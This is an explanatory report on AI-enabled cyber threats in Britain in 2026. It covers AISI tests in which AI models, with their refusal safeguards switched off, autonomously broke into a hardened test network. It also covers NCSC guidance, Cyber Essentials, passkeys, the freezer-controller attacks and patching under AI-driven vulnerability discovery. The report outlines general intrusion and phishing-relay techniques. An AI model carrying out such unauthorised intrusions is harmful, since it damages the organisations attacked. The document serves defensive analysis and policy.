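GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, so we can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this network is above about 78%. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs were on the same one.

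AISI added that the models had done original security research. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. This goes well beyond running familiar tools at high speed, which is roughly how the NCSC had described the agents in real attacks a week earlier. It isn't a new class of attack, though, since good human intruders have always worked this way.

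The results have large limitations. The range had no security staff watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users, and it was smaller than most company networks. AISI can't tell from it whether a model would avoid detection or do any damage in a live network. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

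A misconfiguration in the set-up also gave the models more access to the internal network at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. This makes the test weaker evidence about whether the models could get through a firm's outer defences, but the mistake is rather good evidence for Horne's general complaint. A team of specialists spent five months securing one small network and still left something open by accident, and most firms have bigger networks and no such team.

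The safeguards will matter less once similar abilities reach *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI's reporting suggests that these trail the leading models by four to six months, so the NCSC expects them to have comparable hacking ability sometime in 2027, according to KBY Technologies. AISI found a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap has been shrinking. But AISI also warned that this narrowing did not show whether open models would repeat the big jumps of spring 2026, and the jump to Zero Energy came later still. The NCSC's date is therefore only a reasonable extrapolation.

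On the day of the results, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. As KBY Technologies reports, the agency warned against taking the test as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But it said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, the NCSC's more demanding set of standards for essential services. It also said any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

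"Possible – perhaps likely" isn't on the probability scale, and "a proportion" could mean 2% or 60%. Even so, the statement goes further than any of the November forecasts, because it addresses whether AI could do the breaking in, rather than whether attackers would use AI at all.

The prices in the table may matter more than the speeds. Suppose a criminal expects that a small manufacturer would pay a £10,000 ransom, and that an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. The attempt is then worth £1,000 on average, so it would lose money if a skilled intruder charged £2,000 for a week's work, but make money if AI could do it for $168, or about £125. Only the $168 is a real figure, and it leaves out the cost of collecting the ransom and assumes a model that doesn't refuse. Many small firms have been safe until now because attacking them wasn't worth anyone's time, and AI could change that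 without any new method of attack.

### The defender's advantage

Suppliers and security teams can use the same models. The NCSC wrote in the Review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Martin quotes its reasons, which are that defenders own or operate the environment and "can instrument it, can change it and can define acceptable behaviour".

Defenders have real advantages. A bank can put sensors on every machine it owns, while an intruder sees only the machines they have reached. It can move its customer records to another network over a weekend, so that the intruder's knowledge of the old network no longer helps to find them. It can also decide that payroll computers never need to contact a server abroad, and then investigate any such connection. A defender with AI can do all of this more thoroughly, and can give a model the source code and network plans that an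 outsider has to guess at.

The NCSC added that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on "clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption". Six weeks earlier, in September, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, had been more pessimistic. He wrote that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, so attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up. Chismon began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical ones. If an attacker's agent crashes somebody's server, the attacker can move on. A hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network risks having the agent switch off the wrong machine, so it will want a person to approve each change.

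Chismon and the Review don't quite contradict each other. Martin's later report says the September warning was about the short term, because autonomous defences are not mature enough to rely on, while the Review is about defenders' inherent position. But Horne's appeal is also about the short term, when the agency's own expert expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders do.

The government has tested the optimistic view on its own networks. Officials planned Project DROMOS as a four-week pilot using leading AI models to look for weaknesses in government systems. They then extended it to live systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities", Martin reports. That is impressive if most of the issues were real, but "potential" leaves open whether they were.

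A government trial from earlier in the year gives a better idea of what such a number can mean, though it may not be part of the same effort. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used AI to search their published source code. One team used six AI agents in sequence, each required to challenge the previous one's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after confirming that a backup mechanism was in place. A member of staff then checked every line by hand. Another team ran conventional scanning programs and used a model to investigate whether several small flaws could combine into a serious one.

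The teams spent £13,000 on model usage and made 407 findings, at about £32 each before wages. Some of the flaws were critical, while others were already known and covered by other protections. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. AISI got a similar result on a smaller scale. Its staff spent two weeks using several models to look for flaws in a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems.

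This is good evidence that AI can help defenders who have access to the best models and to experts from AISI and the NCSC. It is weaker evidence that AI gives defenders an advantage over attackers, because the code was public. A hostile state could have run the same search for the same £13,000, and would have needed only one of the critical flaws to work. The government's advantage was that it could fix what it found. But *When AI Leaves the Lab* concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing", because every result still had to go through ordinary review and repair at a human pace. Officials planned a second phase that would include private code, where defenders' inside knowledge should give them a greater advantage.

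### Organisations that can't use the advantage

A council or a small manufacturer has none of these resources. Hinton reports that the NCSC warned in the Review of a widening divide between organisations that can use AI for defence and those that cannot. In May 2025, the NCSC had similarly predicted a growing divide over the next two years between organisations able to keep pace with AI-enabled threats and the rest.

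Buying an AI tool won't close the gap. In May 2026 Ruth C, who heads vulnerability management at the NCSC, warned organisations not to rush into using AI to look for flaws. They would still need to patch their systems, keep a record of their equipment and have people with expertise, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. Weak organisations are weak largely because they lack these things. Comhairle nan Eilean Siar already had a list of vulnerabilities it hadn't fixed, so using AI to find more would not have helped.

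Most organisations don't have to find flaws themselves, which is the best reply to this objection. When a large supplier's AI finds a flaw in a product, customers of every size get the patch. A firm that leaves its email to a big cloud provider doesn't even have to install the patches. The NCSC is also planning two national services, Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre, that would do some of the searching and blocking for other organisations.

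So weaker organisations could share in the advantage if they rent modern systems from a competent supplier, or at least install the updates they receive, which will soon arrive in what the NCSC calls a "patch wave". That argument doesn't hold for the organisations Horne worries about most. A council with a fifteen-year-old server owns the machine and can monitor it and control who logs in, but it can no longer get patches for it, however many flaws AI finds. An attacker can use the same models to search the same software and keep any flaws they find.

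## What counts as basic security

Organisations can do much of what the NCSC means by basic protection without replacing old technology. A council with a fifteen-year-old server, for example, can still change its passwords and disconnect machines that don't need to be online. The agency defines most of basic protection through Cyber Essentials, which has five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. They are meant to protect organisations from "the most common cyber attacks", according to IASME's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* (2025). IASME runs the scheme for the NCSC, and experts from both bodies revise the requirements every year.

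The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) sets out the requirements now in force. They apply to any device or software within the certificate's scope that can accept connections from the internet, connect to it, or control traffic between it and other devices.

### The five controls

Each control helps block some of the four routes behind 88% of incidents at large organisations, but none blocks a route completely. Hinton links patching to the first route, and multi-factor authentication to phishing and stolen accounts. The other entries in the table follow from the requirements.

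| Control | Public-facing applications | Phishing | Valid accounts | Remote services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Hide those that needn't be public | – | – | Hide those that nobody needs |
| Secure configuration | Removes unneeded programs | – | Removes default passwords and spare accounts | Removes default passwords |
| Security updates | Fix known flaws | Fix flaws that attachments exploit | – | Fix known flaws in gateways |
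| User access control | – | Limits what a tricked employee can give away | Makes a stolen password insufficient | Makes a stolen password insufficient |
| Malware protection | – | Blocks malicious attachments | – | – |

A *firewall* is a device or program that decides which network connections to let through. It must block unauthenticated incoming connections by default. Someone with authority has to approve each exception and record the business reason for it, and staff must remove it once it is no longer needed. Firewalls tend to fail through these exceptions. For example, an engineer might open a connection for a weekend so that a supplier can repair a machine, and it is still open two years later because nothing went wrong. A firewall also can't hide a service that has to be public, such as a council's website.

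*Secure configuration* means changing the settings that a product arrives with. New equipment often has an administrator account with a password that anyone can look up, so an attacker can log in without stealing one. The organisation must change such passwords and remove accounts and programs it doesn't need. It must also limit guessing, for instance to ten attempts in five minutes. At that rate an attacker would need 347 days to try every six-digit PIN, the shortest that the NCSC allows for unlocking a device, but could guess a common one such as 123456 much sooner. This control is easy to forget on equipment that people don't think of as a computer.

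Under *security updates*, an organisation has 14 days to install any update that fixes a serious flaw. A flaw counts as serious if the supplier calls it critical or high risk, or if it scores at least 7 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard severity scale. If the supplier gives no details, the organisation has to treat the flaw as serious. It must also remove any software that the supplier no longer supports, or cut the device off from the internet completely. The weak point is a machine that nobody has recorded. The NCSC describes keeping track of equipment as a core security function, but an organisation doesn't have to do it to get the certificate.

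*User access control* covers who can log in and what they can do. Organisations must close accounts when people leave and use multi-factor authentication wherever it is available. Administrators need a separate account for administration, which they must not use for email or browsing. The NCSC illustrates this last rule with an example in which Jody opens a malicious attachment while logged in as an administrator. The ransomware gains Jody's privileges and encrypts all the data on the network. An ordinary account would have limited the damage. The requirements also cover suppliers' accounts, which are easy to overlook because their users aren't on the payroll.

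The NCSC tells organisations not to make passwords expire regularly and not to require a mixture of symbols. It prefers longer passwords, with a minimum of 12 characters, or eight if the system rejects common passwords or asks for a second factor.

For *malware protection*, an organisation can use anti-malware software or allow only approved programs to run. The second option is stricter because it blocks any program not on the approved list, including malware that no security company has seen before. Neither option does much to stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the programs already on the computer.

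The five controls don't require backups or monitoring for intruders, although the NCSC "highly" recommends backups. If ransomware gets through, a certified firm with no backup may be no better off than an uncertified one.

### Multi-factor authentication and passkeys

*Multi-factor authentication* (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, usually on top of a password, such as a code from a phone, a tap on an app or a small physical key. Since the April 2026 revision, an organisation that doesn't use MFA on its cloud services automatically fails the assessment, according to SureCloud, which sells compliance software.

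Most kinds of MFA stop a criminal who has only bought a list of passwords, but many don't stop a phishing site that relays logins to the real site. Suppose the payroll clerk types a password into a fake login page. The attacker's server immediately enters it on the real site, which texts the clerk a code. The fake page asks for the code, and the clerk, who was expecting one, types it in. The attacker's server uses it to log in before it expires. An app that asks the clerk to approve the login has the same weakness, because the clerk believes the login is their own.

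A *passkey* replaces both the password and the code. Heaton explains how it works in *NCSC says passkeys first, passwords second*. The clerk's phone creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the website. At each login, the website sends a challenge, the phone signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Because the challenge changes each time, an attacker who records one signature can't reuse it.

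Passkeys resist phishing because each one belongs to an account on a particular website, as SC Magazine UK's *The NCSC Wants You To Adopt Passkeys* notes. A fake page at a slightly different address can request the passkey, but the phone has none for that address. Software checks the address, whereas with a code the clerk has to notice that it's wrong and may miss it when tired. Physical security keys that follow the same standard, FIDO2, offer the same protection. For the user, using a passkey is like unlocking the phone with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN.

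In January 2025 the NCSC still considered passkeys promising but "not perfect". It was mainly concerned about inconsistency, including the several "flavours" of passkey then in use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Backs Passkeys, Hailing a New Era of Sign-in*. Over the following year the agency worked with the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, and saw passkeys succeed in the National Health Service. At CYBERUK in April 2026 it announced that it would recommend passkeys wherever a service supports them and two-step verification elsewhere, as it explained in *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in*.

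That advice goes further than the NCSC's own certificate requires. Cyber Essentials now counts FIDO2 passkeys as MFA but doesn't require them, and a firm that texts codes to its staff can still pass. The NCSC allows this because it considers any MFA better than none. This is sensible for a small firm that might otherwise give up, but a customer can't tell from the certificate whether the firm's logins would withstand a phishing site like the one above.

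Passkeys don't protect an account if an attacker can persuade a helpdesk to reset it. A recent headline on the FIDO Alliance's website reported that attackers who can't steal passkeys are "enrolling their own", which would let them log in with a valid credential.

### Freezers on the open internet

Horne's request that leaders stop connecting systems to the internet unnecessarily goes further than the firewall control, because it applies even to a system with a good password and every available patch. Flaws, including undiscovered ones, are much harder to exploit if strangers can't reach them. Disconnecting old equipment that no longer gets patches may be the only quick way to protect it.

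The controller that runs a shop's fridges is a small computer, often with a web page for adjusting it remotely. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took over controllers at about 700 sites in France, according to *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report from CERT-FR, the French government's cyber crisis centre. Most of the sites were supermarkets, but they also included small butchers and a slaughterhouse. The attackers changed the defrost settings to high temperatures, which ruined food and started at least 15 fires. Intermarché said its units stayed at 50°C for six hours, according to Heaton's *Who can switch off the equipment your business runs on?* (2026).

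France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Iran's foreign ministry rejected the accusation. The strongest published evidence is that the attackers used the same servers to scout industrial equipment in a way investigators already associated with the unit. They also used FOFA, a tool for scanning the internet for connected devices, which the unit favours but others can use too. Traces of Farsi are even weaker evidence, because anyone can plant them.

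A second wave began on 2 November, the day before Horne's speech. *European Refrigerator Controller Redux* (Austin, 2026) counted at least seven supermarket chains among the victims, in countries from Ireland to Estonia. Danfoss, the Danish manufacturer whose controllers were heavily involved in the French attack, confirmed that its products were involved again (B.T., *Danfoss er igen ramt i cyberangreb*, 2026). The wave eventually reached at least 11 countries, and its victims included British meat suppliers and three sites of France's blood service (Martin, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, 2026). The French report attributes only the October attack. RetailDetail, a trade publication, reported that pro-Russian hackers had claimed the later one, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

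Whether the attacks affected any British firms is also slightly uncertain. Horne spoke at the launch as if they had definitely reached a few, but an NCSC spokesperson later said only that a small number "may have been affected", according to Reuters' *UK finds fix for fridge and freezer vulnerability after European hacks* (2026).

Britain had largely escaped because its refrigeration industry mostly uses other controllers. But in late October Omega Solutions, a refrigeration consultancy, found a serious flaw in the British ones. These controllers came from Resource Data Management (RDM), a Glasgow firm, and the flaw involved weak passwords, according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK agencies coordinate secret operation to secure refrigeration devices* (2026). The security firm Pen Test Partners then found further vulnerabilities and contacted the security services.

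For about three weeks, the NCSC, the environment department and the Food Standards Agency worked with companies in secret to avoid alerting attackers. *Tens of thousands of UK fridges secured from hackers in secret drive* (Ingham, 2026) reports that they took thousands of controllers off the open internet. In some shops, staff pulled out the internet cables and checked the temperatures by hand. A worker at one large chain described taking hundreds of devices offline every day for a week. The agencies and companies seem to have finished before any attacker found the flaw.

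Weak passwords on these controllers had been reported years earlier. In February 2019, researchers found 7,400 RDM devices exposed online and accepting default passwords, according to Security Affairs' *Thousands of RDM refrigeration systems exposed online are at risk*. Marks & Spencer and Ocado were among the organisations using such systems. RDM replied that it would remind customers to set secure passwords, according to Cooling Post's *Hackers expose vulnerable refrigeration systems*. Few details of the 2026 flaw are public, so it may not be identical. Even so, more than seven years passed between a public warning about passwords on exposed freezer controllers and an emergency over the same issue, which makes this a strong example of a weakness "tolerated for far too long", in Horne's words.

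The freezer attacks are a weaker example of what AI adds. NCSC officials said the attacks probably did not need advanced AI because they targeted known vulnerabilities in old technology, according to The Straits Times' *Supermarket fridge attack is just the start, says UK cybersecurity chief* (2026). Exposed devices were already easy to find. The 2019 researchers used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment, much as the 2026 attackers used FOFA.

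Many owners could disconnect quickly once they had a reason to. The number of exposed Danfoss controllers in France had fallen by 71% by 15 October, four days after the French attack (Poireault, 2026, *France: Internet-Exposed Danfoss Controllers Drop 71% After Attack*). Some of those connections were probably useful, because an engineer who can see a failing freezer from the office may save its contents. The usual compromise is to put the controllers behind a VPN. Attackers often target VPN gateways, as the 88% figure reflects, but one gateway is easier to look after than several hundred freezers.

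### The certificate, Plus and the Cyber Assessment Framework

To get the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire about its systems and an outside assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus has the same five controls, but an assessor also tests the systems, for example by scanning a sample of computers for missing updates. According to SureCloud, under the 2026 rules the organisation can't change its answers once testing has begun, which presumably stops it from correcting them to match what the assessor finds.

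Both certificates cover only what the organisation puts in scope. The NCSC encourages firms to include everything, but a firm can certify part of its network if it separates that part from the rest and justifies the choice to the assessor. A supermarket chain could therefore certify its offices and leave out its freezers. If it included the freezers, it would have to change the default passwords and disconnect any controllers that no longer receive updates. According to Heaton, Danfoss said most of the units hit in October were models it had stopped updating, so these two rules would probably have protected many of the French shops.

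Under the *Cyber Assessment Framework* (CAF), the stricter standards for essential services, an assessor judges how well the organisation achieves certain outcomes, and regulators decide what standard to expect in each sector. Cyber Essentials tests whether a firm installed an update within 14 days, while a CAF assessor judges whether its whole approach to vulnerabilities is good enough to keep a service such as electricity running. The CAF also covers detecting intruders and recovering from an attack, the two big omissions from Cyber Essentials. But a CAF assessment takes far more work and judgement than a questionnaire, which makes it unrealistic for a firm with twelve employees.

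### How many organisations take part

Organisations obtained 47,661 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to August 2026, up 19.6% on the year before, and 15,646 at Plus level, up 21.5%. Hinton notes that the 2017 figure was only 6,037.

A certificate lasts 12 months, so a year's total is a fair guide to how many are valid at one time. Britain has roughly 1.4 million private businesses with employees, according to the government's business population estimates. If each basic certificate belonged to a different employer, about 3.4% of these businesses would have one. If the 47,661 already includes Plus certificates, whose holders also need the basic one, the share falls to about 2.3%. The true share is probably slightly lower still, because charities, public bodies and people who work alone can also apply.

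The number of certificates is growing quickly, but from a low base. At 19.6% a year, it would take about 15 years to reach half the number of employers, whereas Horne was talking about the coming months. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, is trying to speed up adoption through a Cyber Resilience Pledge, whose signatories promise to extend Cyber Essentials to their suppliers. This gives suppliers a stronger reason to apply than a speech does, because they might lose contracts without certification.

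It also gives firms a reason to look for the easiest way to pass. Before the stricter rules took effect in April, *Cyber Essentials 2026 Update* (2026), from the IT company Knowall, advised businesses to apply early because the existing framework was "simpler and less demanding". This was good advice for a client that only needed the certificate, and a firm that followed it could remain certified under the old rules until April 2027. Most of the 47,661 certificates were probably issued under the old rules, since the new ones took effect nearly eight months into the NCSC's reporting year.

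### Whether the scheme works

The best-known evidence for Cyber Essentials is the government's statement that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The figure comes from claims records, so it compares insured organisations that chose to adopt the controls with those that did not, rather than groups that were randomly assigned.

Firms that apply for a security certificate probably care more about security to begin with. Suppose that careful firms make a claim once in a hundred years and careless firms once in ten, whether or not they have a certificate. If only the careful ones apply, certified firms will make 90% fewer claims even though the certificate has no effect. Size could also distort the comparison. Smaller firms can get insurance with the certificate, and they may be less attractive to criminals than the larger firms that buy separate cover. Some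 may also forget that they have a policy.

The scheme probably does some good, because selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap, but 92% is likely an overestimate. A fairer test would follow the same firms before and after certification. Better still, the government could offer free certification to a few thousand small firms chosen by lottery and compare their losses with those of the firms that were not chosen.

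The case for the controls is stronger than the case for the certificate. Each control addresses a step that attackers are known to take, and we don't need claims data to see that a freezer controller is safer without a factory password. It is uncertain how many certified firms maintain the controls throughout the year after they pass. A firm can pass in January, open its firewall for a contractor in March and remain certified until the following January.

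A yearly check of minimum controls can't stop a capable state that is willing to use a secret flaw against a chosen target. That is a more fundamental objection, but it applies less to the French attack, in which the suspected state hackers went after hundreds of easy targets and could have skipped any shop whose freezers they couldn't reach.

Horne concedes most of the objection when he calls Cyber Essentials "the starting point". But a medium-sized manufacturer that accepts his advice will find it hard to know what to do next. Cyber Essentials Plus adds testing but no new controls, and the NCSC designed the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) for organisations with security teams. The most useful next steps for such a firm are probably backups, phishing-resistant logins and a complete list of what it has connected to the internet, which the NCSC recommends but Cyber Essentials doesn't require.

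## Patching when flaws are found faster

Cyber Essentials gives organisations 14 days to install updates that fix serious flaws. That limit makes sense only if attackers usually need longer than that to exploit a newly published flaw, and if staff can install all the updates in time. AI puts both conditions in doubt because it helps attackers work faster and helps suppliers find more flaws to fix.

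### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability usually starts as a programmer's mistake that nobody notices, sometimes for decades. A well-meaning researcher who finds it reports it privately to the supplier, and both keep it secret while the supplier writes a patch, a period called an *embargo*. On the agreed day the supplier publishes the patch with a short description of the flaw, and every customer has to install it on every affected machine.

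Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. If the new version checks the length of a filename and the old one didn't, an attacker knows to try a very long filename. This takes far less skill than finding the mistake without the patch, and the attack works on any machine where the patch hasn't been installed.

A flaw that attackers use before a patch exists is a *zero-day*, because the supplier has had no days to fix it. A flaw they use afterwards is an *n-day*, where n is the number of days since publication. In *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, New Zealand's cyber agency, also called the NCSC, described the trend as a shift from "N-days" to "N-hours".

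The most dramatic figures come from Checkmarx, a company that sells software security tools. According to *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026), Checkmarx put the median time from disclosure to exploitation at 840 days in 2018 and under two days now, and expects it to be one minute by 2028. Part of the fall may come from how the time is measured. Attackers have had eight years to first exploit a flaw published in 2018, but only months for one published this spring, so the newer flaw's interval can't be long. The median also leaves out the many flaws that attackers never use.

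Customers, meanwhile, have been taking longer to patch. Heaton cites this year's data breach report from Verizon, the American telecoms company, in which the median time rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. About 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, which overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years.

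The number of published patches that a firm hasn't yet installed is, on average, the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one waits. Suppose ten relevant patches arrive each month and each waits 43 days. About 14 are then outstanding at any moment. If arrivals triple and the firm works no faster, the number rises to 43. To get back to 14, the firm has to install each patch in about 14 days. (The true average wait is probably longer than the median, because a few patches wait for years.)

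When suppliers find flaws faster, promptly patched machines become safer, but unpatched ones may be at greater risk than if nobody had looked, because a flaw that perhaps only one spy agency knew about is now public.

### The patch wave

On 1 May 2026 the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across every kind of software they use. Whitehouse wrote in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* that suppliers and their customers had built up technical debt by putting short-term gains ahead of resilient products, and that AI would now bring about a "forced correction". The Review repeated the warning in November, and the NCSC expects some of the updates to be critical, according to Hinton.

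Whitehouse wrote in May that AI could exploit this debt "when used by sufficiently skilled and knowledgeable individuals". That qualification was out of date by the end of November, because two models had broken into AISI's hardest test network without human help.

The word "wave" also suggests that the rush will pass. It might, if old software contains a limited number of mistakes and AI finds most of them. But nobody knows how many there are, and programmers and the AI models that now write much of their code keep adding new ones.

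Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* gives the fullest account of the NCSC's advice on preparing. The NCSC advises organisations to identify which of their systems can be reached from the internet, then work inwards through cloud services to machines on their own premises. If they can't update everything, it recommends updating the exposed systems first and critical security systems next.

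Organisations should also turn on automatic updates, preferably *hot patches*, which change a program while it is running so nobody has to restart the machine. Microsoft began enabling these by default in May for computers that use its Windows Autopatch service, according to NHS England. Where staff have to install updates by hand, managers should plan for more frequent updates and accept some disruption.

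The NCSC republished its guidance on managing vulnerabilities on the day of the blog post, SQ Magazine reported. The guidance's first principle is to "update by default", meaning that staff should install updates unless they have a reason to delay. The NCSC allows exceptions for safety-critical systems, Security Affairs reports in *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. It also wants vulnerability management to involve senior leaders and reach the board, according to a walk-through by the newsletter Resilient Cyber. That matters because the IT department often can't decide by itself to shut down a system the business relies on, such as ordering.

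The NCSC's advice may have become stricter since. Adkins writes in *How quickly should you install security updates?* that the NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours, but the claim is second-hand and Adkins's company sells help with certification. If the claim is right, a firm could take many times longer than the NCSC recommends and still keep its Cyber Essentials certificate.

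In an episode of the podcast Risky Business on surviving the "bugpocalypse", Whitehouse argued that patching faster isn't enough, and that organisations also need to expose less to the internet and design their systems better. Quick patching reduces the time attackers have to exploit a flaw that already has a fix (an n-day), but it doesn't protect against one that has no fix yet (a zero-day).

### Why a count of fixes is a poor guide to danger

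Horne gives two pieces of evidence that the wave has begun. The first is the thousand or more Linux fixes in a month, all in the kernel, the core of the operating system that shares out the processor and memory among programs. The second, as Martin reports, is that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws at a time. NHS England counted 137 vulnerabilities fixed in one of Microsoft's monthly updates this year, so "hundreds" is believable.

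The counts are good evidence that people are finding flaws faster, but much weaker evidence of danger, partly because they depend on how hard people look. In April Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found in its Firefox browser, whereas the previous Claude model had found 22, a security executive told Computer Weekly. The higher count didn't mean that Firefox had become more dangerous, and the update made it safer for users who installed it.

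The number of flaws also depends on how they are counted. Since 2024 the kernel's developers have given a vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that could conceivably affect security, and many of those fixes are for drivers for hardware that a given server doesn't contain. NHS England singled out three of Microsoft's 137 as critical. Black Kite, which sells software for monitoring suppliers' security, counted more than 48,000 flaws published in 2025 and judged that 58, or about one in 830, posed a genuine threat to companies' supply chains. The company sells a way of picking out those 58, and it counted only flaws that outsiders could detect from public information, so the true number of dangerous ones is surely higher. But it would have to be more than 400 times Black Kite's figure for most of the published flaws to be dangerous.

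An update with 137 fixes takes about as long to install as one with 40. So the wave of fixes would add to a council IT team's work mainly if suppliers released updates more often, or if more updates were too urgent to wait for the monthly round.

### Deciding what to patch first

Most organisations have sorted their patches by severity. The Department for Education's *Vulnerability management policy*, for example, allows 14 days to fix a critical flaw on a virtual machine, 30 for a high one, 60 for a medium one and 90 for a low one. But a severity score describes the flaw, not how exposed the machine is. A critical flaw on a server that only four accountants can reach may be less urgent than a medium one on the company's website.

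In June the American cyber agency, CISA, moved federal departments away from this method. Under its directive BOD 26-04, they have until early December to start ranking flaws on four factors, according to Steelwise, Heaton's consultancy. These include whether the system is exposed to the internet and whether attackers are already using the flaw. The NCSC suggests a similar approach called SSVC, a decision tree that uses exploitation, exposure and likely harm to reach an instruction such as "act immediately" or "wait for the next scheduled update".

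Known exploitation is a useful signal because it is rare. In its alert on *Exploitation of vulnerabilities affecting Citrix NetScaler ADC and Citrix NetScaler Gateway*, the NCSC said attackers were actively using two of the flaws, so administrators knew which to fix first. But somebody has to be attacked before a flaw is known to be exploited. If attackers need only hours, an organisation that waits for confirmation could easily be among the first victims. Exposure is a safer guide because an organisation can establish in advance which of its systems are exposed.

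### What tripling the volume does to one firm

This example is invented but realistic. A food distributor has 200 servers and network devices. Each receives two updates a month, and each update takes a technician half an hour to install, including the backup, the restart and a check that everything still works. The 400 installations therefore take 200 hours a month. The firm's two technicians have 240 hours a month for patching, so they keep up.

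The volume then triples to 1,200 installations, which would take 600 hours. The technicians complete 480 and leave 720 undone, and the next month they fall behind by another 720.

Of those installations, 174 are urgent. Twenty of the systems face the internet, and they need 120 of the installations. The other 54 are the one in twenty of the remaining 1,080 that fix a flaw attackers are known to be using. If the technicians install updates in no particular order, they get through 40% of the urgent ones and leave about 104. If they do the urgent ones first, they finish them all in 87 hours.

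Automation reduces the time technicians spend on each update. Suppose 140 ordinary internal servers can update themselves, and a technician spends three minutes checking each installation. Those checks take 42 hours a month. The remaining 60 systems, including the 20 exposed ones, still need half an hour per update, or 180 hours a month. The total is 222 hours, so the technicians can keep up again.

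| Updates per system each month | Method | Hours needed (240 available) | Installations left undone | Urgent ones left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | By hand, in any order | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | By hand, in any order | 600 | 720 | about 104 |
| 6 | By hand, urgent first | 600 | 720 | 0 |
| 6 | Part automatic, in any order | 222 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | Part automatic, in any order | 444 | 408 | about 150 |
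| 12 | Part automatic, urgent first | 444 | 408 | 0 |

Automation saves 378 hours a month at triple the volume. Prioritising saves no hours, but it changes which patches wait. This becomes valuable when the volume doubles again, because even the automated firm falls behind but still has time for the urgent installations.

Prioritising urgent patches only postpones the others, which pile up, and some of them will become urgent when attackers start to use the flaws they fix. A firm would probably do best to automate patching first and install the remaining patches in one monthly session, since many updates include all the earlier ones.

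The example also assumes that the distributor knows it has 200 systems. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre puts an accurate inventory first in its advice on the patch wave.

### PHP2Shell

The first big public test came in October 2026, with the two flaws that led Edinburgh City Council to take its website offline. The flaws were in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, in The Next Web, reported that security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The security company Malwarebytes, quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), said an attacker could use the flaws to run code on the server without logging in, and then steal data, alter pages or install a hidden way back in.

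PHP's developers scheduled the patches for 21 October at 15:00 British time. In *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, the NCSC told organisations to find every system that ran any version of PHP, starting with those facing the internet, and to watch them for malicious activity. It said organisations that couldn't fix a system immediately should consider taking it offline.

Word of the flaws got out despite the embargo, before the patches were ready, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's December review, *PHP2Shell postmortem*. PHP's source code is public, so anyone who heard that it contained a critical flaw could use an AI model to look for it. Advance notice therefore carries a risk that it didn't carry when such a search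 took an expert several weeks.

Tsai reports an even earlier attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches, against one of the decoy servers Amazon runs to record attacks. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies also saw attempts before the release. The people behind the first attempt may have heard about the flaws through the leak or found them independently, perhaps with the same models the researchers used.

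The attempts increased sharply soon after PHP released the patches, which is consistent with attackers studying the fix. Arghire's follow-up, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026), adds that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The developers had issued fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, and Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes sites on 8.1 and older as the hardest to repair.

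On 22 October the operators of some of the world's biggest websites said hackers had targeted them, which does not mean the hackers got in, according to *PHP releases emergency fixes* (Fadilpašić, 2026). By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Five days is a short time to judge the damage, because an intruder who has installed a hidden way back in may wait months before using it.

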